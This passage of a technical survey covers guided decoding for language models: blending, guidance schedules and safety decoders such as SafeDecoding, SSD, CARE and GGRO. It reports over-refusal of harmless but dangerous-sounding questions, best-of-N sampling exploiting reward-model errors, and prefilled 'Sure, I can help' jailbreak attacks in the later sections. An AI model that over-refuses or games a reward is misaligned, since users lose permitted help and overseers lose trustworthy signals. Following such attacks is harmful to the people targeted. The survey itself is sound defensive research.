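The safeguards didn't preserve fluency for sentiment. Perplexity didn't reveal the problem, since it fell slightly from 42.1 to 41.8. Generating ten samples, discarding repetitive ones and keeping the one with the highest attribute score brought fluency back up to 3.29 and the success rate to 73.7%. This selection step probably contributed more to the final quality than its brief description suggests.

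The safeguards did not prevent repetition either. When guided toward a list of science words and given the prompt "The potato", the model produced readable text at an update size of 0.04. At 0.05, with all other settings unchanged, it repeated the word "experiment" over and over.

For word lists, PPLM normalises each update by dividing it by the largest update size so far in the text, which keeps weak updates weak. Dathathri and colleagues report that this worked better than dividing each update by its own size, which would make every update equally strong, even when a topic word would be out of place.

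### When blending is only a smaller weight

For methods that add guidance to the logits, geometric blending is redundant. Let q(v) be proportional to p(v) · exp(w · r(v)), as in the guidance formula. Then

q(v)^γ · p(v)^(1−γ) ∝ p(v)^γ · exp(γ · w · r(v)) · p(v)^(1−γ) = p(v) · exp(γ · w · r(v))

Blending guidance of weight w with the base model gives guidance of weight γw, where γ is the share given to the guided model. Blending RAD at a weight of 10 with γ = 0.9 is therefore the same as running RAD at a weight of 9. An extra KL penalty is similarly redundant because it only raises the coefficient β in the original objective, which lowers w = 1/β.

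In PPLM, halving the update to the hidden states and blending with γ = 0.5 generally produce different distributions. Blending halves the change in every logit because it acts on the final probabilities, while halving the update generally doesn't, because the logits depend nonlinearly on the hidden states.

Blending at each token also differs from blending the probabilities of whole responses, because the program rescales the probabilities at every step. *PoEM* (2026), which combines existing models to predict the result of reinforcement learning, compared the two on 96-token responses. Switching to whole-response blending barely changed the reward and, in all six settings, moved the result further from the model that PoEM was meant to predict. Blending token by token therefore seems to do little harm, at least in that use.

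### Averaging the probabilities

Arithmetic blending takes a plain weighted average instead:

(1 − γ) · p(v) + γ · q(v)

It behaves quite differently from a smaller weight. With γ = 0.5, the "umbrella" example gives:

| Token | Base model | Geometric, w = 2 | Arithmetic, w = 2 | Geometric, w = 8 | Arithmetic, w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| coffee | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
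| umbrella | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

At w = 2, geometric blending lowers the bad token's probability more than arithmetic blending does, because a token scores well only if both distributions favor it. At w = 8, geometric blending helps little, since it halves the weight to 4, which is still too high. Arithmetic blending always gives the base model's distribution a half share, so "tea" and "coffee" together keep almost half the probability. It is equivalent to tossing a coin at each step to decide whether to apply guidance.

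The guaranteed share protects ordinary words from suppression, but it doesn't usefully limit how far guidance can promote strange ones. Clipping limits both suppression and promotion, while the ∞-Rényi measure limits only promotion.

Arithmetic blending also preserves tokens that the developer may want to remove. If the base model gives an insult a probability of 10% and guidance reduces it to zero, averaging brings it back to 5%. Likewise, if the tail holds 5% of the base distribution, at least 2.5% remains after averaging, and about 40% of 20-token stretches would contain a tail token. Geometric blending keeps a zero at zero, but with arithmetic blending the program has to remove the tail from both distributions before averaging them.

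## Should guidance be equally strong at every position?

Most of the methods described so far use one guidance weight for the whole text. A schedule changes the weight as the text grows. In theory, a constant weight is best when the guide's scores are equally informative at every position, but they probably aren't. The best-known windowed method guides only the first two tokens of a chatbot's answer.

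### Kinds of schedule

Let t be the position of the next token, T the length of the finished text, and s = (t − 1)/(T − 1) the fraction of the text already complete, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Schedule | Weight at position t |
|---|---|
| Constant | w |
| Decaying (linear) | w_max · (1 − s) |
| Rising (linear) | w_max · s |
| Humped | 4 · w_max · s · (1 − s) |
| Windowed | w if a ≤ t ≤ b, otherwise 0 |

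The weight can also follow other curves, such as w/t, which falls to half its initial value at the second token and a tenth at the tenth. The linear and humped schedules depend on T, which usually isn't known in advance in a chatbot, while a window at the start or a weight of w/t depends only on the current position.

### When a constant weight is best

Write Q(v) for the probability that the finished text will have the wanted property if the base model continues alone after token v. *Commitment Before Realization* contains a proof that, for a small weight, guiding one step raises the chance of success by about

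w · Cov(r, Q)

where the covariance is over the base model's next-token probabilities. The proof concerns masked diffusion models, but the algebra needs only the guidance formula. The benefit is zero if the guide scores all tokens alike, or if every token leaves the same chance of success. It is negative if the guide tends to prefer tokens that make success less likely.

The cost follows from the rate at which KL divergence grows with w, given in the previous section. For a small weight, guiding one step costs about ½ · w² · Var(r) nats. If each nat has a price of β, the best weight at that step is

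w = (1/β) · Cov(r, Q) / Var(r)

The last fraction is the slope of a regression line. It measures how much the chance of success improves for each extra point of the guide's score. A constant weight is best when this slope is the same at every position.

In that case, any other schedule causes more divergence than necessary for the same benefit. If the variance of the guide's scores is also constant, a linear decay from 3 to 0 brings the same benefit as a constant weight of 1.5, because the average weight is the same. But the average squared weight is 3 instead of 2.25, so the decaying schedule causes a third more divergence from the base model.

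### Reasons to guide early or late

The case for early guidance is that the opening sets the direction of the text. A review that begins "Unfortunately" will probably be negative, so the first word changes Q a great deal. By the last sentence, few words can change the outcome.

One argument for stronger guidance at later positions is that the guide has more text to judge. A reward model trained on finished answers may give almost arbitrary scores to the first three words, and its slope there would be close to zero. RAD gave longer prefixes more weight in training but keeps the guidance weight constant during decoding. If the guide becomes more reliable as the text grows while the outcome becomes harder to change, the best guidance weight could be highest somewhere in the middle.

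Fluency is another reason for caution at the start, because an odd word in the opening can disrupt the whole text, while one near the end spoils only a sentence. Strong early guidance is therefore safest when every candidate is a natural way to begin.

### Hidden schedules in GeDi and PPLM

GeDi's guidance weight ω stays at 30, but its guidance weakens as the text grows. Write d(v) for the logarithm of a token's probability under the wanted control code divided by its probability under the opposite code. Because GeDi divides by length, and leaving aside any class bias, the log-odds of the wanted class after t tokens are

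(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_t) / t

A new token's evidence therefore counts ten times less at t = 100 than at t = 10. The guide's term in the combined score is ω · log c, where c is the class posterior, and its slope with respect to d(v) is

ω · (1 − c) / t

Guidance fades at later positions and also as the posterior approaches 1. Suppose the log-odds are 0.5, which gives a posterior of 0.62, and one candidate is 20 times as likely under the wanted code as under the opposite one. At t = 10, guidance multiplies that candidate's odds relative to a neutral candidate by 22. At t = 100, the factor is only 1.4. The factor is also about 1.4 at t = 10 if the log-odds are 3, which gives a posterior of 0.95.

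Dividing the log-odds by length also has a benefit. Without it, a text that averaged 0.5 per token would have log-odds of 50 after 100 tokens, and guidance would almost vanish. If the log-odds were −50 instead, the posterior would be near zero, and guidance would apply to each new token at its full weight of 30.

GeDi's filter doesn't fade in the same way. It ranks tokens by their posteriors, and dividing every d(v) by t leaves the ranking unchanged. At t = 100, the favoured candidate above raises the posterior only from 0.622 to 0.629, so the τ rule, with its threshold of 0.8, keeps almost no tokens. The filter then depends on the ρ rule, which may still discard the base model's most probable word, even though the weighted probabilities are close to the base model's. If the posterior is well above 0.8, the τ rule keeps nearly everything and the filter has little effect.

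PPLM can limit its updates to a window of token positions. Large updates cause repetition, which Dathathri and colleagues suggest countering by making the updates smaller or stopping them after a certain point. Their sample texts repeated themselves much less when they applied updates only for the first 20 tokens and left all other settings unchanged. Stopping early probably works only if a loop has not yet begun, since the base model reinforces repetition on its own.

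### SafeDecoding guides two tokens

In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to make chatbots decline harmful requests without making them less helpful with ordinary ones. They noticed that when a model is about to comply with a harmful request, words that could begin a refusal are still among its most likely first tokens. Earlier research had also shown that a model that opens by agreeing usually goes on to comply. They therefore guide only the opening of the response.

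The guide is a copy of the base model, called the expert, with extra training in refusing. To make the training data, Xu and colleagues put 36 harmful queries to the base model and kept only the responses that GPT-4 classed as refusals. For each of the first two tokens, SafeDecoding then works as follows:

1. Both models rank the vocabulary. The program finds the smallest k for which their two top-k lists share at least five tokens, and the shared tokens become the candidate set.
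2. Each candidate gets the score p(v) + 3 · (p′(v) − p(v)), where p is the base model's probability and p′ the expert's.
3. The program chooses a token according to these scores.

From the third token on, the base model continues alone, with greedy decoding.

The score equals 3p′(v) − 2p(v). Suppose the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 90% and "I", as in "I cannot", 5%, while the expert gives them 5% and 70%. "Sure" then scores −1.65 and "I" scores 2. If the two models agree exactly, as they nearly do on many harmless questions, the score is simply p(v) and guidance has no effect. Greedy decoding can use negative scores because it needs only a ranking, but sampling requires converting the scores into probabilities first.

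Guiding only the first two tokens limits the damage to fluency. For any per-step limit on KL divergence, the maximum total over a 200-token answer is a hundredth of what it would be with guidance throughout. The base model generates the other 198 tokens without guidance, and it can continue naturally from a refusal.

Xu and colleagues stopped guidance early because they expected guiding every token to make the answers too cautious, and because it would require running the expert for the whole response. With the two-token window, the time per token rose by only 7% for Vicuna-7B and 3% for Llama 2 7B.

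They also varied the settings on Vicuna. Safety improved as they increased the weight, the window and the candidate set, then levelled off at a weight of 3, a window of two tokens and a candidate set of seven tokens, slightly more than the default of five. These tests measured only safety, so they suggest that a short window is enough, but don't show that a longer one would have harmed the text.

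Guidance had a small effect on the quality of answers to harmless prompts, leaving them about as clear as before but somewhat less helpful. The average score on MT-Bench, a set of assistant tasks rated from 1 to 10, fell from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2. Another benchmark, Just-Eval, rates answers out of 5 and includes clarity, the closest measure to fluency. Clarity rose from 4.78 to 4.84 for Vicuna and fell from 4.89 to 4.82 for Llama 2, while helpfulness fell by about 0.2 for both.

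The main weakness of the window is that nothing keeps the rest of the text consistent with its opening. In 31 of 250 responses, the model first refused and then complied.

### Later tests of SafeDecoding

Two later papers, *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) and *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), used SafeDecoding as a baseline. Their results show that how much SafeDecoding reduces performance depends heavily on the model and the task. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

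| Tested by | Model | Test | Unguided | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 15.9% | 14.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 32.3% | 31.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | GSM8K | 24.6% | 15.5% |
| Fang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 72.3% | 72.2% |
| Fang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | MT-Bench | 6.56 | 5.80 |
| Fang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 88.7% | 89.1% |
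| Fang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | MT-Bench | 7.01 | 7.01 |

Vicuna's loss of nine points in mathematics is surprisingly large for a change to two tokens. This may be because a different opening leads the model into a different style of answer, such as giving a result without working it out.

Another test used harmless questions that sound dangerous. On Llama 2 7B, a language model acting as judge classed 20.0% of unguided answers and 28.4% of SafeDecoding's answers as refusals. A search for typical refusal phrases, however, flagged 26.8% and 65.6%. Many of SafeDecoding's answers seem to contain refusal wording and then help anyway. Such answers can be grammatical but incoherent, and perplexity would probably not reveal the contradiction.

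Guiding only the first tokens generated also does little if the opening of the response has already been supplied. When Wang and colleagues supplied the first 10 to 40 tokens of a harmful response, SafeDecoding made the continuation hardly any safer than it was without guidance.

### Guidance that can return later

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) addresses this problem by keeping guidance available throughout the text. It uses a small expert, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, to guide models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The expert drafts three tokens at a time, and the large model computes its own probabilities for all three in parallel. After every seven tokens, SSD calculates the match ratio, which is the share of those tokens that came from the expert's draft and were accepted.

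A high ratio suggests an ordinary request. The program then uses a shared candidate set like SafeDecoding's, this time with at least ten tokens. If none of the large model's top few tokens are in the shared set, it uses the large model's own top ten instead. A low ratio suggests that the models disagree about whether to comply, and the program switches to the union of their two top-ten lists. (The published pseudocode has this comparison the wrong way round.)

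The choice between intersection and union affects fluency. An intersection excludes a token unless both models rank it fairly high. The union admits anything in the small model's top ten, however unlikely the large model finds it. For the Llama 2 models, the score in union mode is

0.2 · p_large(v) + 0.8 · p_small(v)

so the small model largely writes the text. In intersection mode, its share is 0.3.

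SSD varies guidance mostly through its switching rule. The threshold for the match ratio starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.1 each time the mode stays the same, so after about 42 tokens without a change, a switch to the union becomes almost impossible. The weight in intersection mode can also decay, but with the published settings it decays only for Vicuna, from 0.45 to 0.3, because the weight for the Llama 2 models starts at its minimum.

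Clarity ratings stayed within 0.02 of the unguided models'. SSD was also more helpful than SafeDecoding on all three models, and its rate of judged refusals on the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions was 20.8%, close to the unguided models' 20.0%. Results on mathematics were less consistent. SSD scored much better than SafeDecoding with Vicuna, at 22.4%, but worse with Llama 2 13B, at 26.5% against 31.5%. Continuous guidance from a weaker model can evidently reduce accuracy more than a brief intervention does when the task requires the stronger model's reasoning.

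SafeThinker keeps the two-token window but changes how the token is chosen within it. Fang and colleagues point out that when the models disagree strongly, SafeDecoding has to go far down both rankings to find five shared tokens, and the expert's preferred refusal may still not be among them. SafeThinker therefore computes the cosine similarity between the two models' probabilities over the shared tokens. If the similarity is below 0.2, it takes the expert's most likely token. Otherwise it mixes the probabilities, with a weight of 0.2 for the base model and 0.8 for the expert.

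SafeThinker scored 6.39 on MT-Bench with Llama 3, above SafeDecoding's 5.80, but this is weak evidence for the new rule because a classifier first sorts the prompts and sends only uncertain ones to guided decoding. In a routing test with Qwen2.5, only 6 of 160 MT-Bench prompts and none of the mathematics problems were sent to guided decoding. The expert, a fine-tuned model, answered nearly all the rest by itself, so the scores mostly reflect its performance.

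### Position-by-position correction

A two-token window may also be too short for some goals. In *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025) applied SafeDecoding with its original settings to a model trained for helpfulness, using safety-trained versions as experts. The answers stayed helpful, but safety improved only slightly, and the safety score for adult content remained very low. Xu and colleagues had seen large safety gains, but on different models and with prompts designed to bypass safety training.

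Tran and colleagues proposed a finer schedule of their own. They found that safety training raises the logits of words such as "Unfortunately" even after a prompt made of random tokens, and that the size of the increase varies with position. For each of the first 20 positions, they averaged the difference between the safety-trained model's logits and the earlier model's over 500 random texts. During decoding, they subtract the average for position i from the safety-trained model's logits:

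corrected logits = f(text so far) − bᵢ

In one setting, the corrected model's answers beat those of a reference model 67% of the time, up from 59%, while safety remained high. Correcting only the first five or ten positions worked about as well, which again suggests that most of the benefit comes from correcting the opening. Some answers stayed unhelpful even after the correction removed the negative first word. The same vector applies to every prompt, so it can remove a general habit but can't adapt to a particular text.

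### Schedules in diffusion language models

Masked diffusion models fill in their blanks over many steps, usually beginning with the tokens they are most confident about, so a schedule varies the weight from step to step instead of from position to position. The usual guide is the model itself without the prompt. If ℓ(v) is a token's logit with the prompt and ℓ₀(v) its logit without it, the guided logit is

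ℓ(v) + w · (ℓ(v) − ℓ₀(v))

In *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter*, Zhou and Van de Cruys (2026) compared learned guidance schedules with seven simple ones on LLaDA-8B. They used reinforcement learning to train a small network to choose a guidance weight between 0 and 3 at 30 points during generation. They then averaged its choices into one fixed schedule per task, which can be used without the network.

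The tasks were to write a sentence containing ten keywords, shorten a sentence to 40–80% of its length, and reverse the sentiment of a review. The table gives success rate and perplexity under GPT-2 for generation in 60 steps. The last column covers rewriting negative reviews as positive.

| Schedule | Keywords | Length | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 71.4% / 61 | 76.0% / 302 | 32.8% / 137 |
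| Linear, rising | 73.8% / 62 | 85.4% / 375 | 38.0% / 301 |
| Linear, decaying | 66.2% / 89 | 65.6% / 397 | 27.0% / 99 |
| Cosine, rising | 70.6% / 67 | 87.2% / 379 | 38.2% / 326 |
| Cosine, decaying | 68.0% / 88 | 63.2% / 399 | 26.0% / 95 |
| Humped | 73.8% / 65 | 78.0% / 295 | 38.6% / 163 |
| Inverted hump | 68.8% / 76 | 75.0% / 543 | 29.8% / 141 |
| Learned | 74.6% / 56 | 92.8% / 206 | 40.2% / 110 |

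Zhou and Van de Cruys conclude that rising schedules improve control but harm fluency, while decaying ones do the opposite. Their results support this for sentiment. For keywords, however, the decaying schedules had both lower success and higher perplexity than the rising ones. The schedules also differ in average strength as well as shape, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape. Over a whole text, the linear schedules average a weight of 1.5, the hump 2 and the inverted hump 1.

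The learned schedules had the highest success rate on all three tasks. Each task had 500 test items, so the 0.8-point lead on keywords is only four sentences and could be chance, but the gain on length is much larger. The perplexity results are less convincing because training rewarded low GPT-2 perplexity, which made up half the reward for keywords and 45% for length.

The sample texts support the improvement. With 30 steps, constant guidance produced "flooding flooding flooding meaning meaning" in a sentence about a ship, while the learned schedules produced readable sentences with almost no such repetition. Also at 30 steps, the humped and learned schedules both reached 78.8% keyword success, with perplexities of 157 and 88 respectively.

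The learned weights rose and then fell for keywords and length, and declined from the start for sentiment. Although the learned schedule for turning negative reviews positive declined, the simple decaying schedules gave the worst results on that task. Evidently the level and timing matter as well as the general shape. The learned schedules also changed with the number of steps, so a developer can't simply stretch one to fit a different number.

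### When guidance stops being needed

*Commitment Before Realization* reports a direct test of switching guidance off. It covers 13 tasks with 200 prompts each, again on LLaDA, with a weight of 2 and 64 steps. For each prompt, the experimenters guided the first part of the generation and let the base model finish, then repeated this with different switching points. They defined the commitment horizon as

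a* = the earliest step t such that S(u) ≥ S(T) − ε for every u ≥ t

where S(u) is the success rate when guidance stops at step u, S(T) is the rate with guidance throughout, and ε is the tolerated loss.

On the 12 tasks where a horizon could be found, the median horizon was between 16% and 42% of the way through decoding. Stopping guidance there kept success within three percentage points of full guidance or improved it. On the sentiment task, success rose from 66.6% to 70.8%, so late guidance had been lowering it. In three groups of tasks for which the paper reports the figure, between 55% and 78% of the text was still blank at the median horizon.

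Stopping guidance early also made the text more predictable, and possibly better. On new generations for 905 prompts with a known horizon, stopping early reduced perplexity from 123 to 85 and model evaluations from 128 to 84, while success was 82%, compared with 83% under full guidance. These tests used a guidance weight of 2, so they don't show whether stopping early would repair the severe damage reported in the same work at a weight of 4.

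No single stopping point suits every prompt. Some prompts succeeded without guidance, and some did worse with it. On those 12 tasks, between 4% and 49% of prompts had no safe stopping point in the first 60% of the steps. The type of task explained only about 10% of the variation in horizons. Finding a prompt's horizon takes many trial generations, and a predictor that needed less compute, based on the model's confidence, didn't transfer to new kinds of task. A cautious alternative is to stop later. In a test that filled eight blanks at a time after the switch, stopping at a late cutoff fixed for each task had a success rate 11.6 percentage points higher than stopping at each prompt's measured horizon, but needed 75 model evaluations per text instead of 43.

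### What may not carry over to left-to-right models

An early step in a diffusion model can fill a late position in the text. LLaDA, for example, can place a required keyword near the end of a sentence while most of the sentence is still blank. A left-to-right model has to write the preceding words first, so guidance towards a keyword or a rhyme must last until the word appears. Guidance towards a refusal or a tone can stop sooner, because the opening makes the model more likely to continue that way.

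How long guidance needs to last also depends on whether the base model has been given the goal. In the diffusion experiments, the prompt states the goal and remains in the model's input after guidance stops. In many uses of guided decoding, only the guide represents the goal. If a reward model has been steering GPT-2 towards positive reviews, only the text so far keeps the review positive once guidance ends. In such cases, a window that is long enough for LLaDA may be too short.

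The guides also differ in what makes them reliable. Comparing logits with and without the prompt doesn't rely on a reward model judging an unfinished answer, so we can't tell from the diffusion results how much a left-to-right system would gain by waiting for a longer prefix. A developer could estimate this by having the base model finish many partial texts and measuring how well the guide's scores at each position predict the final reward. The way that relationship changes across positions gives the shape of the schedule.

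## When can guided and unguided steps be mixed?

SafeDecoding guides a fixed window of two tokens, but a program can instead spread guided steps through the text, at random, at regular intervals, or only when some signal triggers them. It can also let the base model write whole blocks unguided and then use the guide to choose between them. In all these methods, the base model chooses most of the words, so their success depends on how much a few guided choices can achieve.

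### Random and regular mixing

Suppose the program tosses a biased coin before each token, applies guidance with probability λ, and otherwise samples from the base model. Token v can then arise in either of two ways, and its total probability is

P(v) = λ · q(v) + (1 − λ) · p(v)

Sampling from the guided distribution with probability λ at each step, and from the unguided one otherwise, is equivalent to arithmetic blending with weight λ on the guided distribution. Choosing at random takes less computation than calculating the average, because the guide runs only at guided steps. At λ = 0.1, ARGS would run its reward model about a tenth as often as usual.

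When guidance is weak, guiding a random fraction λ of steps at weight w gives nearly the same probabilities as guiding every step at the lower weight λw. When guidance is stronger, random guiding does worse. In the "She poured a cup of" example, guiding one step in ten at weight 2 raises the mistaken "umbrella" from 2% to 8% and lowers "coffee" from 38% to 36%, even though the guide scores "coffee" above "tea". Guiding every step at weight 0.2 raises "umbrella" only to 3% and raises "coffee" to 40%.

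Guiding at fixed intervals means drawing, for example, every tenth token from the fully guided distribution, without any averaging. When guidance is weak, guiding every tenth step at weight w gives the same benefit as guiding every step at w/10, but causes ten times the KL divergence, because the divergence grows with the square of the weight. The guided step may also fall in the middle of a word, where there is nothing useful to choose.

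The program can instead vary λ with the base model's uncertainty. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, do this to generate practice solutions for training a model in mathematics. They average its probabilities with those of a stronger expert, whose share is

min( 1, H / γ )

where H is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution and γ is a cutoff taken from the entropies in the batch. To save time, the model drafts several tokens and the expert checks them in parallel. The program never rejects a draft token with a probability higher than the expert's share at that step, so it keeps most drafts where the model is confident.

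### Choosing between unguided blocks

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* describes a method in which the base model generates K alternative blocks of M tokens each, and a prefix scorer, trained to predict the final reward from unfinished text, rates them. The method keeps the best block and repeats the process from there, without directly altering any token's probability.

Choosing the best of K sampled blocks limits the damage a bad guide can do, because it makes any particular block at most K times as likely as it was before. If 1% of the base model's blocks contain nonsense, and the guide always scores nonsense highest, choosing among six blocks raises the rate to 5.9%. Token-level guidance has no such limit as its weight grows.

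For a response of L tokens, the KL divergence from the base model is at most

⌈L/M⌉ · ( log K − (K − 1)/K )

where ⌈L/M⌉ is the number of blocks. With six candidates, each block adds at most 0.96 nats. A 128-token response therefore has a limit of 3.8 nats with 32-token blocks, 15.3 with 8-token blocks, and 123 if the program chooses every token separately.

The experiments used a small PaLM 2 model and compared the method with best-of-K sampling, which generates K complete responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. When the reward was response length, blockwise selection with K = 6 matched best-of-50 in both length and KL divergence. The upper bounds on KL divergence also agree if the responses took about three blocks, because choosing among six candidates three times and choosing among 50 once both give a bound of 2.9 nats.

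For helpfulness and harmlessness, guiding individual tokens hardly improved on methods that retrain the model, while blockwise selection improved on them substantially, though neither matched best-of-K. Shorter blocks generally gave a lower win rate against the base model at the same KL divergence. The longest blocks tested had 32 tokens, because longer ones would have removed the method's efficiency advantage over best-of-K. These experiments use KL divergence as a proxy for lost quality and don't measure fluency separately.

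### Inserting words where the base model is uncertain

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) uses a small instruction-tuned model to guide a much larger base model. Whenever the base model's most likely token has a probability below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the model family, the small model supplies one word. The base model then continues alone until its top probability falls below the threshold again.

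They chose this signal after comparing models before and after instruction training. They counted a position as affected by training if the trained model's top token was not among the untrained model's top three. With a threshold of 0.5, the signal flagged over 80% of these positions but only 11% of all tokens.

Across 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, Llama 2 70B averaged 33.8% alone and 57.9% when the 7B chat model supplied some of the tokens, compared with 56.7% for the 70B chat model. In most tests, about 10% of the tokens came from the small model, mostly formatting and transitions such as "Great" or "Here".

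Fei and colleagues also tried averaging the two models' probabilities at every position, which is close to tossing a fair coin to choose which model picks each token. On a smaller sample, averaging scored 48.0% with Llama 2, compared with 58.0% for nudging, and trailed nudging by about five points with the other two model families. This may be partly because averaging lets the small model interfere with the reasoning, which the large model does better.

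GPT-4o rated the nudged answers about as highly as those of the large instruction-trained models, on dimensions including clarity. But the text can be awkward where one model takes over from the other. One answer about passwords begins "As a helpful assistant, you are correct that", probably because one model started the sentence and the other continued it differently.

### Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization

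Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, combine inserted tokens with a choice between blocks. Their method, GGRO, needs only a reward model as its guide. It works in segments:

1. The base model writes with greedy decoding until the entropy of its next-token distribution exceeds a threshold, which ends the segment. The threshold is 1.5 (presumably in nats) for safety and helpfulness and 2.0 for reasoning.
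2. The program computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the segment's opening token. This estimates, for every token in the vocabulary at once, how the reward would change if that token came first instead.
3. The token with the best estimate becomes the new opening, and the base model rewrites the rest of the segment.
4. After up to eight versions, the program keeps the one with the highest reward and moves on.

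(The published formula has a minus sign before the gradient, which taken literally would select the token with the worst estimate.)

Inserted tokens made up 9.7% of the text at a threshold of 1.5. The share ranged from 16.2% at a threshold of 0.5 to 3.1% at 2.5.

GGRO doesn't restrict these tokens to those with high probability under the base model. Lin and Zhang consider only the 25 tokens with the best gradient scores, but they always take the top one, so this limit has no effect. When they sampled from the gradient scores instead, the method often inserted incoherent or unlikely tokens, and accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 95% to 89%. Restricting the opening token to the base model's top k would add a safeguard and take little compute.

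The table gives the main results for Llama 3.1 8B. Each attack paired a harmful request with a ready-made opening for the answer, "Sure, I can help with that." Gemini 2.5 Pro rated helpfulness out of 10. MMLU-Pro is a difficult test covering many subjects.

| Method | Successful attacks | Helpfulness | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 54.0% | 8.03 | 84.0% | 44.1% |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 8.12 | 92.0% | 51.4% |
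| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 8.67 | 92.8% | 52.5% |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 8.75 | 94.3% | 54.0% |

In direct comparisons of helpfulness judged by Gemini, GGRO beat ARGS by 52% to 36% and virtually tied with best-of-64, 45.3% to 44.7%. GGRO's clear advantage over best-of-64 is in resisting attacks, but it also refused more harmless requests (3.6% against 0.4%).

Much of the improvement comes from choosing between segments. Without the gradient, the base model wrote every candidate segment itself. Accuracy was still 93% on ARC-Challenge and 52.9% on MMLU-Pro, but the attack success rate rose to 38%. The inserted token matters most when the base model would rarely write a good segment by itself.

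Lin and Zhang compared GGRO's rewards with those of best-of-N, but not with those of ARGS. On MMLU-Pro, best-of-N's reward kept rising as they gave it more samples, but its accuracy peaked and then fell, a sign that it was exploiting errors in the reward model. With more rewriting, GGRO's reward rose moderately and levelled off, while its accuracy kept improving.

Lin and Zhang didn't measure fluency separately. The best indication of how guidance affects it comes from SEA, a baseline that uses reward gradients to adjust the logits of the whole response. SEA scored 7.34 for helpfulness, below the unguided model, which they attribute to incoherent text. SEA differs from their method in other ways too, but the result supports using noisy gradients at only a few positions.

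### Checking the text and rolling back

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses guidance only after a guard model detects harmful content. The system holds back the latest 40 tokens from the user, and the guard model checks the text every 20 tokens. If a check fails, the system deletes the 40 tokens and writes them again with guidance, up to five times. Harmless answers should pass through unchanged.

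They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with two kinds of guidance at full strength. They measured quality as the rate at which GPT-4o judged the answers better than its own.

| Guidance | Applied to | Harmful responses | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | Every token | 6.55% | 0.01 |
| Contrastive decoding | Rewritten tokens only | 4.57% | 49.63 |
| ARGS | Every token | 11.59% | 53.12 |
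| ARGS | Rewritten tokens only | 6.59% | 56.20 |

The contrastive result exaggerates the benefit of selective guidance. Hu and colleagues subtract the logits of an uncensored version of the same model and apply no plausibility constraint. At full strength, the subtraction cancels everything the two models agree on, including most of their knowledge of grammar, so one would expect a collapse. The comparison with ARGS is fairer and shows a three-point gain in quality and safer answers.

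These scores also average over many responses that the program left unchanged. Judging by the reported waiting times, the contrastive version rewrote a 40-token stretch an average of only 0.44 times per response. Hu and colleagues did not score the rewritten stretches separately, so those stretches could be much worse than the average.

The best overall balance came from changing the context instead of the probabilities. After a rollback, the model writes a short self-criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized" and then continues. This gave 4.53% harmful responses and a quality of 55.95, compared with 10.06% and 58.34 for rolling back and sampling again without the self-criticism.

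Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, decide when to guide by measuring how much the model's token probabilities differ from those of a small safety-trained expert. At each step, they add half the sum of the absolute differences, a value between 0 and 1, to a running total that gradually decays. When the total reaches a threshold, they combine the two models for one token, much as SafeDecoding does, and reset the total.

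With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on school mathematics was 81.5% unguided, 78.8% with this method and 68.7% with SafeDecoding. But Shen and colleagues describe SafeDecoding as correcting every token, so they may not have tested the original two-token version. Their own method avoids unnecessary guidance but still runs the expert at every step, because each step requires both models' probabilities.

### Evidence that a few steps decide the outcome

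Most of the evidence for guiding so few tokens comes from studies of reasoning models. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that about half the tokens in a model's written reasoning had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were often points where the reasoning could take different directions.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The two versions preferred different tokens at only about 1% to 4% of positions, and the trained model's choice was almost always among the original's top five. Replacing the original's tokens with the trained model's at these positions reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, while replacing them with random alternatives from the top 20 did not improve on the original's accuracy.

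With greedy decoding, correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's answer, so the exact match is less impressive than it sounds. The informative finding is that this takes so few corrections.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides a stronger test because it varies the number of replaced tokens. Inserting a small share of the trained model's token choices into the original model's text gradually recovered the accuracy gained from training. Two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B were almost identical to the original at more than 83% and 98% of token positions, respectively.

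This pattern may not hold for every goal. In the same work, supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example texts, changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did. Guidance towards a writing style may also need to change many words. In *LPDP* (2026), which covers generating DNA sequences, the benefit of guiding more steps depended on the task. Guiding 8, 16 and 32 steps gave rewards of 6.66, 7.96 and 9.04 on one task. On another, the reward rose from 0.64 with 8 guided steps to 0.83 with 16, then stopped improving.

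### When selective guidance fails

If a few steps decide the outcome, one wrong choice at such a step can undo the steering. In the reverse experiment in *Sparse but Critical*, the trained model generated the text except for a small share of tokens from the original model, and accuracy fell back to the original model's level.

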